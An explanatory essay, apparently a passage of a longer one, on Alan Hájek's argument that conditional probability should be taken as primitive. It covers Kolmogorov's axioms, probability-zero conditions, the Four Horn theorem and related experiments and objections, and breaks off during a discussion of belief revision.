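# Hájek's case for taking conditional probability as primitive

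## Two ways to order the definitions

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another, such as the probability that a die shows two given that it shows an even number. An unconditional probability, sometimes called "absolute", has no stated condition. Almost every textbook since about 1950 starts with unconditional probability and defines conditional probability as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. Some philosophers and mathematicians prefer to take conditional probability as primitive (undefined) and treat unconditional probability as a special case. The philosopher Alan Hájek makes the most prominent argument for this approach in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003).

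The two orders give the same answers to everyday questions about a fair die. To see where they might differ, the reader needs the standard axioms, the ratio formula, and a fact about continuous quantities that surprises most people.

### Kolmogorov's axioms

The standard axioms come from the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published them in German in 1933. The English edition, *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov 1950), begins with a set of elementary outcomes, later called the sample space. For one throw of a die it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome is in the set, so "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. The events must form an algebra (Kolmogorov's word is "field"), which means that the whole sample space is an event and that whenever A and B are events, so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". With only six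 faces, one can simply count all 64 subsets as events.

A probability function P then assigns a real number to every event in the algebra, subject to three rules:

- P(A) is never negative.
- The whole sample space has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Kolmogorov counts five axioms at this stage because he lists two conditions on the algebra separately. The axioms don't determine the probability of any particular face. If we also assume that the die is fair, each face has probability 1/6, and we can calculate other probabilities by addition. P(even) is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. P(odd or less than four) is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, where we subtract 1/3 because the faces one and three are counted twice.

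These rules are enough for finite problems. For infinite ones Kolmogorov adds a sixth axiom: if a sequence of events shrinks, each inside the one before, until no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities must shrink to zero. He proves that, given the other axioms, this amounts to countable additivity, which is the form in which most people now learn it. If A1, A2, A3 and so on form an endless list of events, no two of which can happen together, then

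P(A1 or A2 or A3 or ...) = P(A1) + P(A2) + P(A3) + ...

Suppose somebody throws the die until a six comes up. The probability that the first six comes on throw n is (5/6)^(n−1) × 1/6, since n − 1 failures have to come first. These probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so by countable additivity the probability that a six eventually comes up is 1. To cover such cases, Kolmogorov also extends the algebra to a sigma algebra, in which the union of an infinite sequence of events is itself an event.

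Countable additivity is more contentious than the other rules. It rules out a lottery with one ticket for each whole number in which every ticket has the same probability of winning. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to 1, but the sum is infinite if each probability is positive and zero if each is zero. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti concluded that the axiom should be dropped, and in an example of this kind he gave each possibility probability 0 and their disjunction probability 1. Kolmogorov himself wrote that infinite probability spaces are only idealised models of real random processes, and that he restricted himself "arbitrarily" to those that satisfy the axiom because researchers had found the restriction useful.

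### The ratio formula

Conditional probability appears in Kolmogorov's book a few pages after the first axioms, as a definition. In the notation of this subject:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

For the die, the event "two and even" is just the event "two", so

P(two given even) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

Supposing that the die shows an even number rules out one, three and five. The remaining three outcomes have a total probability of 1/2, so dividing each of their probabilities by 1/2 makes the total 1 again and keeps their proportions the same.

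Kolmogorov points out that, for any fixed B with positive probability, the scaled-up numbers obey all the axioms in their own right. They are never negative, they add in the usual way, and the whole sample space still gets 1. B itself gets 1 too, as one would hope. Multiplying the formula out gives a product rule,

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B),

and since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", one can write the product in either order. Equating the two versions yields Bayes' theorem, P(B given A) = P(A given B) × P(B) / P(A), which turns a conditional probability around. In the die case, P(even given two) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/6) = 1, which is right, because two is even.

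The proviso is there because division by zero is undefined. It matters because many possible events have probability zero. If only impossible events did, the proviso would be harmless, since there is little reason to ask how likely the die is to show two given that it shows seven.

### Why zero does not mean impossible

Suppose an infinitely fine dart thrown at the interval of real numbers from 0 to 1 is as likely to land in one region as in any other of the same length. The probability that it lands in a given stretch is then the length of that stretch, so it is 1/2 for the left half and 1/10 for the part between 0.3 and 0.4.

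If probabilities are non-negative real numbers, the probability that the dart lands exactly on 1/4 must be 0. The point 1/4 lies inside a stretch of length 1/10, so the probability is at most 1/10. It also lies inside a stretch of length one in a billion, so the probability is at most one in a billion. Any positive real number is too big, because some stretch around 1/4 is shorter than that number.

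The same reasoning works for every other point in the interval. But the dart has to land somewhere, and wherever it lands, an event of probability zero happens, so an event can have probability zero without being impossible.

The whole interval has probability 1 even though every point in it has probability 0. This is consistent with countable additivity, which covers only events that can be arranged in a list (first, second, third and so on). There are too many points between 0 and 1 for any such list, so the axiom doesn't let us add up their probabilities to get the probability of the interval. Fractions can be listed, so the axiom does apply to them, and the probability that the dart lands on a fraction is 0.

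As with the dart, when a quantity varies continuously, an exact value can be possible and still have probability zero. The exact moment at which a radium atom decays is one example. The same is true of an endless series of die throws in which no six ever comes up. Kolmogorov remarked that his axioms give the impossible event probability zero, "but the converse is not true".

The proviso rules out, for example, the condition that the dart lands on either 1/4 or 3/4. This condition has probability 0, so the ratio would be 0/0, which is undefined. Kolmogorov knew this, and in a later chapter he gave a more general definition of conditional probability, using an integral, that covers many such conditions. But most philosophers mean the simple ratio when they speak of "the definition".

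### What the numbers measure, and what they are for

The axioms leave open what a probability is, and two readings matter most for what follows. A credence is a rational agent's degree of belief. De Finetti identified it with the price the agent regards as fair for a bet that pays one unit if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. A chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the probability that a radium atom decays within a given year. The two can differ for the same event. Suppose a fair die has already come to rest under a cup. The philosopher David Lewis held that the past is no longer chancy, so on his view the chance that the die shows two is now either 0 or 1, while someone who has not looked should still have a credence of 1/6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adds a third concept, the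 degree to which a body of evidence objectively supports a hypothesis. Several of the early writers who started from conditional probability had this concept in mind.

Conditional probabilities do a good deal of work under the first reading. Kenny Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, picks out three main jobs, of which the most familiar is updating. An agent who becomes certain of some evidence E, and learns nothing else, should move to a new credence in each proposition A equal to the old conditional one:

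new P(A) = old P(A given E).

Somebody who learns that the die under the cup shows an even number should raise their credence in "two" from 1/6 to 1/3. But evidence often falls short of certainty. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases that uses a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, such as "even" and "odd". If a glimpse in bad light makes the person 80% confident that the number is even, their new credence in "two" is 0.8 × P(two given even) + 0.2 × P(two given odd), or 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 0, about 0.27. The glimpse changes the probabilities of "even" and "odd", and these, together with the old conditional probabilities, determine the new probability of everything else.

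We also use conditional probability to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, whether or not anyone obtains that evidence. Philosophers have proposed several measures. One is the difference P(H given E) − P(H). If H is "two" and E is "even", this is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. Another is the ratio of P(E given H) to P(E given not H). Here P(E given H) is 1 and P(E given not H) is 2/5, because two of the five other faces are even, so the ratio is 2.5. These measures have different scales, and philosophers disagree about which is best, but each uses a conditional probability.

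The last of Easwaran's jobs for conditional probability is in decision theory. Suppose a player can throw either a fair die or a loaded one that shows six half the time, and a six pays £12. The probability of a six depends on which die the player throws, so Jeffrey's theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Throwing the fair die is worth 1/6 × £12 = £2, and throwing the loaded one is worth 1/2 × £12 = £6. Causal decision theorists object that this is the wrong probability to use in some cases, and instead use something like the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent performed the act. Both calculations give the same values in this game.

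Theories of chance and causation also use conditional probability. Lewis held that later chances come from earlier ones by conditioning on the complete history in between, and many accounts of causation start from the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable.

### Starting from the other end

Everything so far has followed Kolmogorov's order, with P(A) first and P(A given B) defined from it. The reverse order fits in one line:

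P(A) = P(A given T), where T is a necessary truth.

T can be any proposition that could not have been false, such as "everything is identical with itself". Supposing such a proposition adds no information, so the probability of "two" given T is still 1/6.

Both sides accept this equation. Someone who begins with the ratio can prove it as a small theorem, since "A and T" is equivalent to A, T has probability 1, and P(A)/1 is P(A). Someone who begins with conditional probability uses it to define P(A). This second approach needs axioms for a function of two propositions, and the ratio formula then follows as a theorem wherever P(B) is above zero. The two sides therefore disagree about which notion explains the other, and about how to handle conditions for which the ratio is undefined. Kolmogorov allowed that the theory's basic concepts could be chosen differently, and he defended his own choice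 for its simplicity.

The view that conditional probability comes first is older than Kolmogorov's axioms. In *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of his 1921 book, the economist John Maynard Keynes held that probability is a relation between a proposition and a body of knowledge. "No proposition is in itself either probable or improbable", he wrote, just as no place is distant in itself. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson and Harold Jeffreys also treated conditional probability as basic. Jeffreys's postulates, as reproduced in MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability*, include the data in the statement by calling a proposition impossible or certain "on the data". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took the same approach in his work on the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis.

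De Finetti held a similar view, though he thought of probability as personal opinion and rejected objective relations of support. He insisted that every evaluation of probability is conditional on the information available to the person making it.

Keynes was making a point about what probability means, and formal systems came later. According to Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, the philosopher Karl Popper, in 1934, and de Finetti, in 1936, were the first to treat conditional probability formally as the basic notion. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published his own axioms in 1955. Taraldsen (2019), in *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces*, traces them to a practical need to work with measures whose total is infinite, such as length on the whole real line. An infinite total cannot be scaled to 1, so length cannot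 serve as an unconditional probability over the line. But given that a point lies between 0 and 4, the probability that it lies between 0 and 1 can be 1/4.

In 2003, Hájek added the argument that the ratio fails even as an account of what people ordinarily mean by conditional probability. He argued that it fails when the condition's probability is imprecise or missing, as well as when it is zero.

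## The ratio as an analysis, and the Four Horn theorem

Hájek's argument requires that the ratio formula could be wrong. He accepts that it couldn't be if it only defined a new term, "P(A slash B)", as short for P(A and B) / P(B). He objects that people read the symbol as "the probability of A given B", and those words already had a meaning. A formula meant to capture an existing concept is what philosophers call an analysis, and it fails if it gives the wrong answer, or no answer, where the concept has a clear one.

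### Analysis or stipulation

Hájek draws part of his evidence from how philosophers argue. Frank Jackson, in a 1987 book on conditionals, insists that conditional probability is defined as the ratio. He is defending Adams' Thesis, the view that the assertability of "if A, then B" depends on the speaker's probability for B given A. One of his examples is "If unemployment drops sharply, the unions will be pleased". Jackson remarks that this is highly assertable, and that the unions' pleasure is very probable given a sharp drop. He calculates no ratio to show this and expects the reader to see it at once. Brian Skyrms and John Earman also call the ratio formula a definition, but Hájek finds both later relying on intuitions about conditional probability, Skyrms in a theory of laws of nature and Earman in a defence of Bayesian confirmation. If "conditional probability" meant only the ratio, these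 would have to be intuitions about ratios, which is hard to believe.

Ordinary speech supports the same conclusion. People say that something is likely given something else, or improbable if something else happens, without having met the formula. Hájek compares the formula to logicians' stipulation that the "material conditional" is true whenever A is false or B is true. That stipulation can't settle whether the English word "if" works the same way. He quotes Dorothy Edgington, who wrote that "Axiomatizations are not the life-blood of a theory" and that their definitions have to fit concepts already in use.

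The stipulative view also makes some real disagreements look like confusion. *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (2021) follows an approach that treats the probability of C given A as a basic degree of belief, which can have a value whenever A is logically possible, even if P(A) = 0. The paper presents this as a more general account of conditional probability. If the ratio formula fixed the meaning of "conditional probability", the paper would be describing a different concept.

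Still, there is a case for treating "conditional probability" as a technical term. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes Kolmogorov's general definition as a philosophical shift, after which conditional probability appears as "something defined within the mathematics". *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* treats the ratio as one of several usages of the term and recommends different notations for them. It concerns the propensity theory, on which a chance is the tendency of an experimental setup to produce an outcome. Each setup then has its own probability function, and we can still define ratios within it.

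But a stipulation does not explain why the ratio should guide anyone's learning or decisions. When P(B) is above zero, there are good reasons why it should, such as arguments about fair bets. When P(B) is zero, the ratio is undefined, but someone who might learn B still needs to know what to believe afterwards, even if we don't call the answer a conditional probability. The stipulative view therefore protects the formula from refutation but does not show that it can serve every purpose for which people use conditional probability.

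A defender of the ratio could instead admit that there is an ordinary concept of conditional probability and propose to improve on it. Mathematicians hold that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, which conflicts with many people's intuitions about size, and Hájek agrees that those intuitions should give way. So he needs to show that we should keep our intuitions about conditional probability. For conditions of probability zero, his reason is that Kolmogorov's general definition gives many of the same values as intuition.

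Another risk of relying on an ordinary concept is that people may disagree about what it contains. Anjum, Mumford and Myrstad, in *Conditional Probability from an Ontological Point of View*, agree with Hájek that conditional probability is primitive, but they think the ratio misleads even where it is defined. In one of their examples, the ratio formula makes "sugar is sweet" highly probable given "sugar is soluble", and they object that this seems to make the sweetness depend on the solubility. If sound, this objection would count equally against the axiom systems that start from conditional probability, since these agree with the ratio whenever P(B) is above zero. But it is not very convincing. Someone certain that a die shows less than seven should remain certain of it given that the die shows an even number, without being committed to any connection between the two.

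### Whether people compute the ratio

If conditional probability is an ordinary concept, psychologists can study how people apply it. In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) tested whether people judge the probability of A given B by estimating P(A and B) and P(B), as they would if asked for each separately, and then dividing the first by the second.

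In the first experiment, 45 Princeton students looked at 12 sets of 20 coloured triangles, squares and circles. A screen showed each set four times, for one second each, and shuffled the positions so that nobody could count the shapes. The student then answered one question, such as the probability that a randomly chosen shape was red, that it was a red square, or that it was square assuming it was red. The same set came back later with the other questions, apparently without anyone noticing. The researchers could therefore divide each student's answer about red squares by their answer about red shapes, and compare the result with their answer to the conditional question.

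The ratios were much too high. For sets in which the true conditional probability was 0.33, the direct answers averaged 0.35 and the calculated ratios 0.70. Where the true value was 0.89, the direct answers averaged 0.82 and the ratios 1.03, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. The ratio exceeded the direct answer on about 80% of trials. One cause was that students overestimated conjunctions. When a tenth of the shapes had both features, the average answer was 0.19.

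A second experiment, with 45 other students, added a question about P(not-A and B). This made it possible to test a different calculation:

P(A and B) / [P(A and B) + P(not-A and B)].

Mathematically this is the same ratio, since the two terms in the denominator add up to P(B). But people's estimates of those two terms added up to more than their estimates of P(B). In the third experiment, the researchers asked 557 people online questions about future events, such as how likely people are to walk on Mars by 2050 if the American and European space agencies merge by 2030. Each person answered only one kind of question about each pair of events, so here the researchers compared group averages.

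| Average values in Zhao and colleagues | True value | Direct answer | P(A and B) / P(B) | Ratio with the divided denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, low | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Experiment 2, medium | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Experiment 2, high | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Experiment 3 | none | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The second calculation predicts the direct answers far better, but Zhao and colleagues call their work preliminary and say the calculation may not describe the steps people actually take. They also point out that someone may estimate P(A and B) differently when making a conditional judgment than when answering a separate question about it.

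*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) suggests another source for the mismatch. It proposes that people judge probabilities from a small sample of remembered or imagined cases, and correct for the small sample by moving their estimates towards 1/2. In the model, this is like adding a few made-up cases on each side of the question. Suppose someone recalls ten shapes, of which three were red and one was a red square. With one made-up case added on each side, their estimate is (3 + 1)/12 = 1/3 for "red" and (1 + 1)/12 = 1/6 for "red square". Dividing gives 1/2, although only one in three of the red shapes they recalled was square. So a ratio of two separately corrected estimates can be too high whatever the person understands by "given".

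These findings seem to be weak evidence against the ratio as an analysis. An analysis states what conditional probability is, and people can judge a quantity without calculating it from its definition. A driver may correctly guess that a trip's average speed was about 50 miles an hour without dividing the distance by the time. Zhao and colleagues say that their interest is descriptive rather than normative. People's unconditional estimates are often inconsistent too. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 participants estimated P(A), P(B) and P(A and B), and on 56% of trials no probability function fit all three estimates. Few people would take this as evidence against the addition rule. The experiments with shapes also used only conditions of positive probability, where Hájek agrees that the ratio gives the right value.

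The results lend some support to the claim that there is an ordinary concept to analyse. The students' direct answers were mostly closer to the truth than the ratios calculated from their other answers, and they showed little tendency to confuse P(A given B) with P(B given A).

### The theorem and its proof

After arguing that the formula is an analysis, Hájek tries to show that difficult cases for it, which he calls "trouble spots", are unavoidable. These are propositions that could be true but to which a probability assignment gives probability zero, an infinitesimal probability (positive but smaller than every positive real number), an imprecise probability, or no probability at all (a probability gap). A probability is imprecise when we represent someone's opinion by a set of probability functions that disagree about the proposition.

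His Four Horn theorem concerns uncountable collections, which are those too large to list, like the points between 0 and 1. Take any probability assignment on an uncountable algebra of propositions over an uncountable sample space. The theorem states that at least one of the following is true:

- It gives probability zero to uncountably many propositions.
- It gives infinitesimal probability to uncountably many propositions.
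- It gives no probability to uncountably many propositions.
- It gives imprecise probability to uncountably many propositions.

The core of the proof is a counting argument about an uncountable collection of mutually exclusive events, such as the dart's landing on each particular point. The argument assumes for now that each event has a real number as its probability. At most ten of the events can have a probability of 1/10 or more, because eleven would have a total of at least 11/10, and the total for exclusive events can't exceed 1. In general, at most n of the events can have a probability of 1/n or more.

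Every positive real number, however small, is at least 1/n for some whole number n. So any event with positive probability belongs to one of the finite groups just described: those with probability at least 1, at least 1/2, at least 1/3, and so on. If we list the members of the first group, then those of the second, and so on, every event with positive probability will eventually appear, so there are only countably many of them. Since the whole collection is uncountable, uncountably many of its events have probability zero.

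The proof adds up only finitely many probabilities at a time, so it still holds if we reject countable additivity, as de Finetti did. It also doesn't require the dart to be equally likely to land in regions of equal size.

Even if some events lack a real-valued probability, the counting argument still shows that only countably many can have a probability of at least 1/n for some n. Each of the uncountably many others has probability zero, an infinitesimal probability or no probability at all. At least one of these three groups must be uncountable, because three countable groups together contain only countably many events. Regularity, the requirement that only impossible propositions get probability zero, rules out the first group. If a regular function is also defined on every event in the collection, it must give infinitesimal probabilities to uncountably many of them.

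Imprecise probabilities need a different argument. Suppose that someone's credence in rain tomorrow is imprecise between 0.4 and 0.6. If the weather doesn't affect the dart, then for every positive r up to 1, the probability that it rains and the dart lands between 0 and r is also imprecise, between 0.4r and 0.6r.

To prove this in general, choose two functions P1 and P2 from the set that represents the opinion, and a proposition D on which they differ. They also differ on not-D. Every proposition in the algebra consists of a part that implies D and a part that excludes it. If there were only countably many parts of each sort, there would be only countably many ways to combine them, but the algebra is uncountable. So there are uncountably many propositions on at least one side of the division. Suppose they are the ones that exclude D (otherwise, exchange D and not-D). If P1 and P2 differ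 on uncountably many of these, the proof is finished. If not, they agree on uncountably many, and for each such proposition A,

P1(D or A) = P1(D) + P1(A)

P2(D or A) = P2(D) + P2(A).

The last terms are equal but the terms for D are not, so P1 and P2 differ on "D or A". Different choices of A give different propositions of this form, so uncountably many propositions have imprecise probabilities.

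### The premise about propositions

The mathematical result does not apply to a fair die, because the die's algebra is finite and every possible event has a probability of at least 1/6. To cover such cases, Hájek adds the metaphysical premise that there are uncountably many mutually exclusive propositions, such as one for each point where the dart could land. The die's probability function leaves the probabilities of these propositions undefined, so it too has uncountably many trouble spots.

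This extension is rather trivial. The function assigns no probability to "the dart lands on 1/4" only because whoever modelled the die had no interest in darts, and that isn't a defect. Easwaran similarly suggests that some gaps are propositions outside the scope of the probability function. The theorem is more interesting when the function is supposed to represent all of an agent's credences, or all the chances in the world.

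One can also reject the premise. Easwaran considers two reasons to do so. The first is that human minds are finite. He replies that science treats as meaningful every hypothesis of the form "this quantity is greater than p/q", where p and q are whole numbers. There are only countably many of these, but together they generate a hypothesis for every exact real value. The second reason is that quantum mechanics makes space and time discrete. He replies that although charge and spin come in fixed units, quantum mechanics sets no specific lower limit on the precision of an interaction.

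That step uses infinitely many comparisons, since no finite number of them can determine an exact value. Someone who allows only finite combinations can therefore keep a countable algebra and avoid the theorem. The drawback is serious, because they have to give up the sigma algebras that mathematicians use for continuous quantities.

### From trouble spots to counterexamples

The theorem concerns only unconditional probabilities. It shows that trouble spots exist, but a trouble spot refutes the ratio formula only if some conditional probability has a value there that the formula does not give. When P(B) is zero, the ratio is undefined, but perhaps P(A given B) is undefined too. When P(B) is infinitesimal, the ratio is well defined, so Hájek needs a separate objection about infinitesimals. When P(B) is imprecise, one can calculate the ratio for each probability function in the set and check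 whether the results agree.

Hájek connects the theorem to conditional probability with the premise that every proposition that could be true has probability 1 given itself. He regards this as self-evident and would consider giving it up "a desperate last resort". If he is right, each zero or gap yields a counterexample, since P(B given B) is 1 while P(B and B) / P(B) is undefined. But someone who thinks the ratio defines conditional probability will reject the premise for conditions whose probability is zero or undefined, and Easwaran, who doesn't defend the ratio, doubts the premise for conditions that have already been ruled out. Counterexamples would be more persuasive if they involved informative values, such as 1/2, that conditional probability must have to serve its purpose.

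That requires particular examples, and a single good one would be enough. Hájek makes this point when he calls the uncountable supply "just icing on the cake". The theorem adds a reason to think that the defender of the ratio can't avoid the problem by choosing a better-behaved probability function.

### The argument in numbered steps

The whole case for making conditional probability primitive can be set out like this:

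1. "The probability of A given B" expresses a concept that people have independently of the ratio formula, so the formula is an analysis and can be wrong.
2. Every probability assignment has trouble spots.
3. At some trouble spots, P(A given B) nevertheless has a definite value.
4. The ratio P(A and B) / P(B) does not supply that value.
5. So the ratio formula is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability.
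6. Any other analysis in terms of unconditional probabilities would fail as well.
7. Every unconditional probability equals a conditional one, because P(A) = P(A given T), where T is a necessary truth.
8. So conditional probability is the primitive notion, and we should define unconditional probability in terms of it.

After Step 5, Hájek still accepts the ratio formula as a constraint: whenever P(A and B) and P(B) have precise values and P(B) is above zero, the probability of A given B must equal their ratio. This is also how he answers John Barker and Christian Piller, who object that the argument proves too much because it would also have us reject the theorem that P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). Someone can have a credence of 1/6 that a die shows two without any credence that it shows two while it is raining in Moscow, so the left side can have a value when the right side doesn't.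 Hájek agrees that we should keep the theorem, because the right side was never an analysis of P(A). The equation applies when all its terms have values, and he thinks the same is true of the ratio formula.

Step 6 looks like the weakest step. The failure of one formula doesn't show that every formula must fail. Kolmogorov's general definition also starts from unconditional probabilities, and it handles many conditions of probability zero. Hájek's support for this step therefore comes mainly from cases where the unconditional probabilities that any formula would need are imprecise or missing. Easwaran finds those cases much less convincing than the cases of probability zero. He concludes that whether conditional probability is fundamental depends on how good the alternatives to the ratio are.

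Both sides accept the equation in step 7, so it doesn't settle the dispute by itself. But it does show an asymmetry, since P(A given T) has a value whenever P(A) does, whereas on Hájek's view P(A given B) can have a value when P(B) has none. Someone who grants step 6 could still resist step 8 by taking both notions as basic and linking them with the product rule. But it seems excessive to have two basic notions when we can use step 7 to define one from the other without losing anything.

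## Conditions with probability zero

Whether P(A given B) has a value when P(B) is zero may depend on why P(B) is zero. The dart could land exactly on 1/4, even though the probability of this is zero. But once everyone has seen a coin land heads, "tails" has probability zero because the coin can't have landed tails.

### Seven judgments

Let Z be the proposition that the dart lands exactly on 1/4. Hájek's examples come down to seven judgments.

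| Judgment | What supports it |
|---|---|
| P(Z given Z) = 1 | Logic |
| P(not-Z given Z) = 0 | Logic |
| P(a necessary truth given Z) = 1 | Logic |
| P(a necessary falsehood given Z) = 0 | Logic |
| P(a fair coin lands heads given Z) = 1/2 | Independence |
| P(the dart lands on 1/4 given that it lands on 1/4 or 3/4) = 1/2 | Symmetry |
| P(a random point on the globe is in the western hemisphere given that it is on the equator) = 1/2 | Symmetry |

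One correct judgment from this list is enough to refute the ratio as an analysis of conditional probability. Hájek thinks that even this is more than he needs, because whether a value exists matters more than what it is. Someone who believes that the answer in the sixth case is 1/3 still disagrees with the ratio formula, which gives no answer. Hájek assumes that the dart is equally likely to land in regions of equal length only to make the answer obvious.

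The four logical judgments are hard to deny, but they give little support to the conclusion that conditional probability is primitive. A defender of the ratio formula could add a clause for conditions that are possible but have probability zero: P(A given B) is 1 if B entails A, and 0 if B entails not-A. This gives all four values without treating conditional probability as basic. A cruder repair, which the logician Ernest Adams adopted, sets P(A given B) to 1 whenever P(B) is zero. Pfeifer (2019) points out in *Probability Logic* that not-A then gets 1 as well, although the two values ought to add up to 1.

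In the fifth judgment, the coin has no connection with the dart, so supposing that the dart hits 1/4 gives no reason to change one's opinion of the coin. To account for this, the defender would need a clause saying that P(A given B) equals P(A) when A and B are independent. But the usual test of independence is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and when P(B) is zero every proposition passes it, because both sides are zero. Z even passes the test with itself, so the new clause would make P(Z given Z) equal to P(Z), which is 0.

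### The dart at one of two points

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, argues that the set-up doesn't determine whether the sixth judgment is correct. That judgment looks as safe as the earlier ones, since nothing in the set-up seems to favour 1/4 over 3/4.

Suppose somebody records the square root of the dart's position. A dart at 1/4 gives a record of 1/2, and a dart at 3/4 gives √3/2, or about 0.87. The record is at most y when the position is at most y², which has probability y². The probability density of the record, meaning the probability per unit length near y, is therefore 2y. This is 1 at 1/2 and about 1.73 at 0.87.

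So a very short stretch of records around 0.87 is about 1.73 times as probable as an equally short stretch around 1/2. Someone who thinks in terms of the records might conclude that if the record is one of these two numbers, the probability that it is 1/2 is 1/(1 + 1.73), or about 0.37. But "the record is 1/2" and "the dart is at 1/4" describe the same event, and the condition is also the same event under both descriptions, so the same conditional probability would have to be both 0.37 and 1/2, which is impossible.

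One can avoid the contradiction by ruling that the points in any finite set are equally probable, given that set, however the quantity is distributed (as long as each single point has probability zero). Myrvold shows that no other rule avoids it if the answer for the evenly distributed dart is to be 1/2, because a change of scale can make any such quantity evenly distributed. But the rule gives odd results for a quantity that almost always falls very close to 1/2. Given that the quantity is exactly 1/2 or exactly 9/10, the rule makes the two equally probable, even if 9/10 is many standard deviations away. Myrvold concludes that the answer 1/2 for the dart depends on a symmetry that we choose to impose.

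Hájek could say that this dispute is only about the size of the value. But if the set-up fixes no value, neither answer can be right or wrong. This seems to separate chances from credences.

The objection is serious for chances, because it is hard to see what in the world would make the value 1/2 if the throwing mechanism does not, but it is weaker for credences. An agent can adopt the equal-probability rule, and the product rule allows it, because P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B) becomes 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which holds for any value of P(A given B). Hájek needs only that such a credence is permissible. If two rational people can agree on every unconditional probability but disagree about the dart pair, their unconditional credences do not determine their conditional ones.

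Judgments of independence and symmetry can also conflict. In an example by the philosopher Cian Dorr, which Myrvold discusses, somebody tosses a fair coin once a day through an infinite past and an infinite future. Let Past be the proposition that it landed heads on every day before today, and Future the proposition that it will land heads on every day after today. Both have probability zero. Suppose they are equally probable given that at least one is true. By independence, today's toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads given either one. So Past is twice as probable as "Future, and heads today".

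If the whole comparison is moved forward by one day, Past becomes "Past, and heads today", and "Future, and heads today" becomes Future. The first is half as probable as the second, so the odds, which were 2 to 1, are now 1 to 2. But all days are alike in the set-up, so the move should not change the odds. Dorr keeps the symmetry between days and accepts that, given Past, today's toss is certain to be heads. Myrvold finds this no better than giving up the symmetry, and would rather leave the probabilities undefined and keep both principles for conditions of positive probability.

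### Conditions already ruled out

Hájek also uses conditions that are already known to be false or have been settled as false. Suppose that a coin landed heads at noon. On Lewis's view that the past is no longer chancy, the chance at 12:01 that the coin landed tails is 0. Hájek holds that the chance of tails given tails is still 1, but the ratio is undefined because its denominator is 0.

Credences provide similar cases. Someone starts with a credence of 1/2 that a die shows an odd number, learns that it does, and updates by the ratio formula. Their credence in "even" is now 0, so the formula gives no value for P(even given even). Updating by the formula can therefore create conditions with probability zero, even when there are only six possible outcomes.

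In the argument about determinism, Hájek considers the chance, at 12:01, that an eclipse will occur at 15:52 given that an eclipse will occur at 15:52. If the chance of an eclipse is strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio formula gives the value 1, and likewise for "no eclipse" given "no eclipse". But Lewis and others hold that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. If so, one of the two conditions has chance 0 in such a world, and the formula leaves the chance conditional on it undefined. Whether both conditional chances exist would then depend on whether the world is deterministic. Hájek objects that an analysis of a concept should not have empirical consequences.

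By itself this is a weak objection. The average height of the people in a room is undefined if the room is empty, and we have to look to find out whether it is, but that isn't a fault in the definition of an average. The argument works only if the chance of an eclipse given an eclipse is 1 whatever the physics, which is the first judgment in the table. It does show how much the ratio would leave out if every chance were 0 or 1. The ratio would be defined only for conditions with chance 1, and P(A given B) would then always equal P(A), so conditional chances would add no information to unconditional ones.

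Easwaran rejects all the cases in which the condition has been ruled out, because none of the purposes of conditional probability requires them. Nobody has to update on something they have completely ruled out. An agent choosing what to do doesn't need the probability of an outcome given an act that they didn't perform, and chances do not change in response to events that never happened.

He compares these cases with indicative conditionals, such as "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". He suggests that this sounds right because we allow that we could be wrong about the assassination. If we imagine that we have ruled out every possibility that Oswald is innocent, the sentence becomes hard to interpret. The subjunctive conditional "If 7 hadn't been a prime number, then 8 would have been" perhaps makes sense. But the indicative "If 7 isn't a prime number, then 8 is" seems acceptable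 only in the logician's sense, in which a conditional with a false first part is automatically true.

Game theory offers a possible exception. A player may need to work out what to expect after a move that no rational opponent would make, and the game theorist Adam Brandenburger has argued that this sometimes requires probabilities given such moves. Easwaran replies that rationality doesn't exclude these moves with certainty, the way seeing a coin land heads excludes tails. The distinction is reasonable, but unconditional probabilities don't capture it. Once we've seen heads, "the coin landed tails" has probability 0, but so does "the dart will land on 1/4", so we need something besides these probabilities to determine which possibilities are still open.

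### Supposing what one has rejected

People sometimes ask what they should think if something they are sure of turns out to be false. In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, Makinson (2011) explores this question by comparing conditional probability with the theory of belief revision, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, without degrees. The set includes everything that follows logically from its members. Expansion adds a sentence A to the set, along with everything that then follows. Revision first removes enough that the set no longer implies not-A, and then adds A.

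Expansion and revision give the same result when A is consistent with the existing beliefs. But suppose someone believes the die shows an odd number, and A is "the die shows an even number". Expansion produces a contradiction, from which every sentence follows. Revision removes "odd", perhaps along with some of the beliefs that supported it, and produces a consistent set that contains "even".

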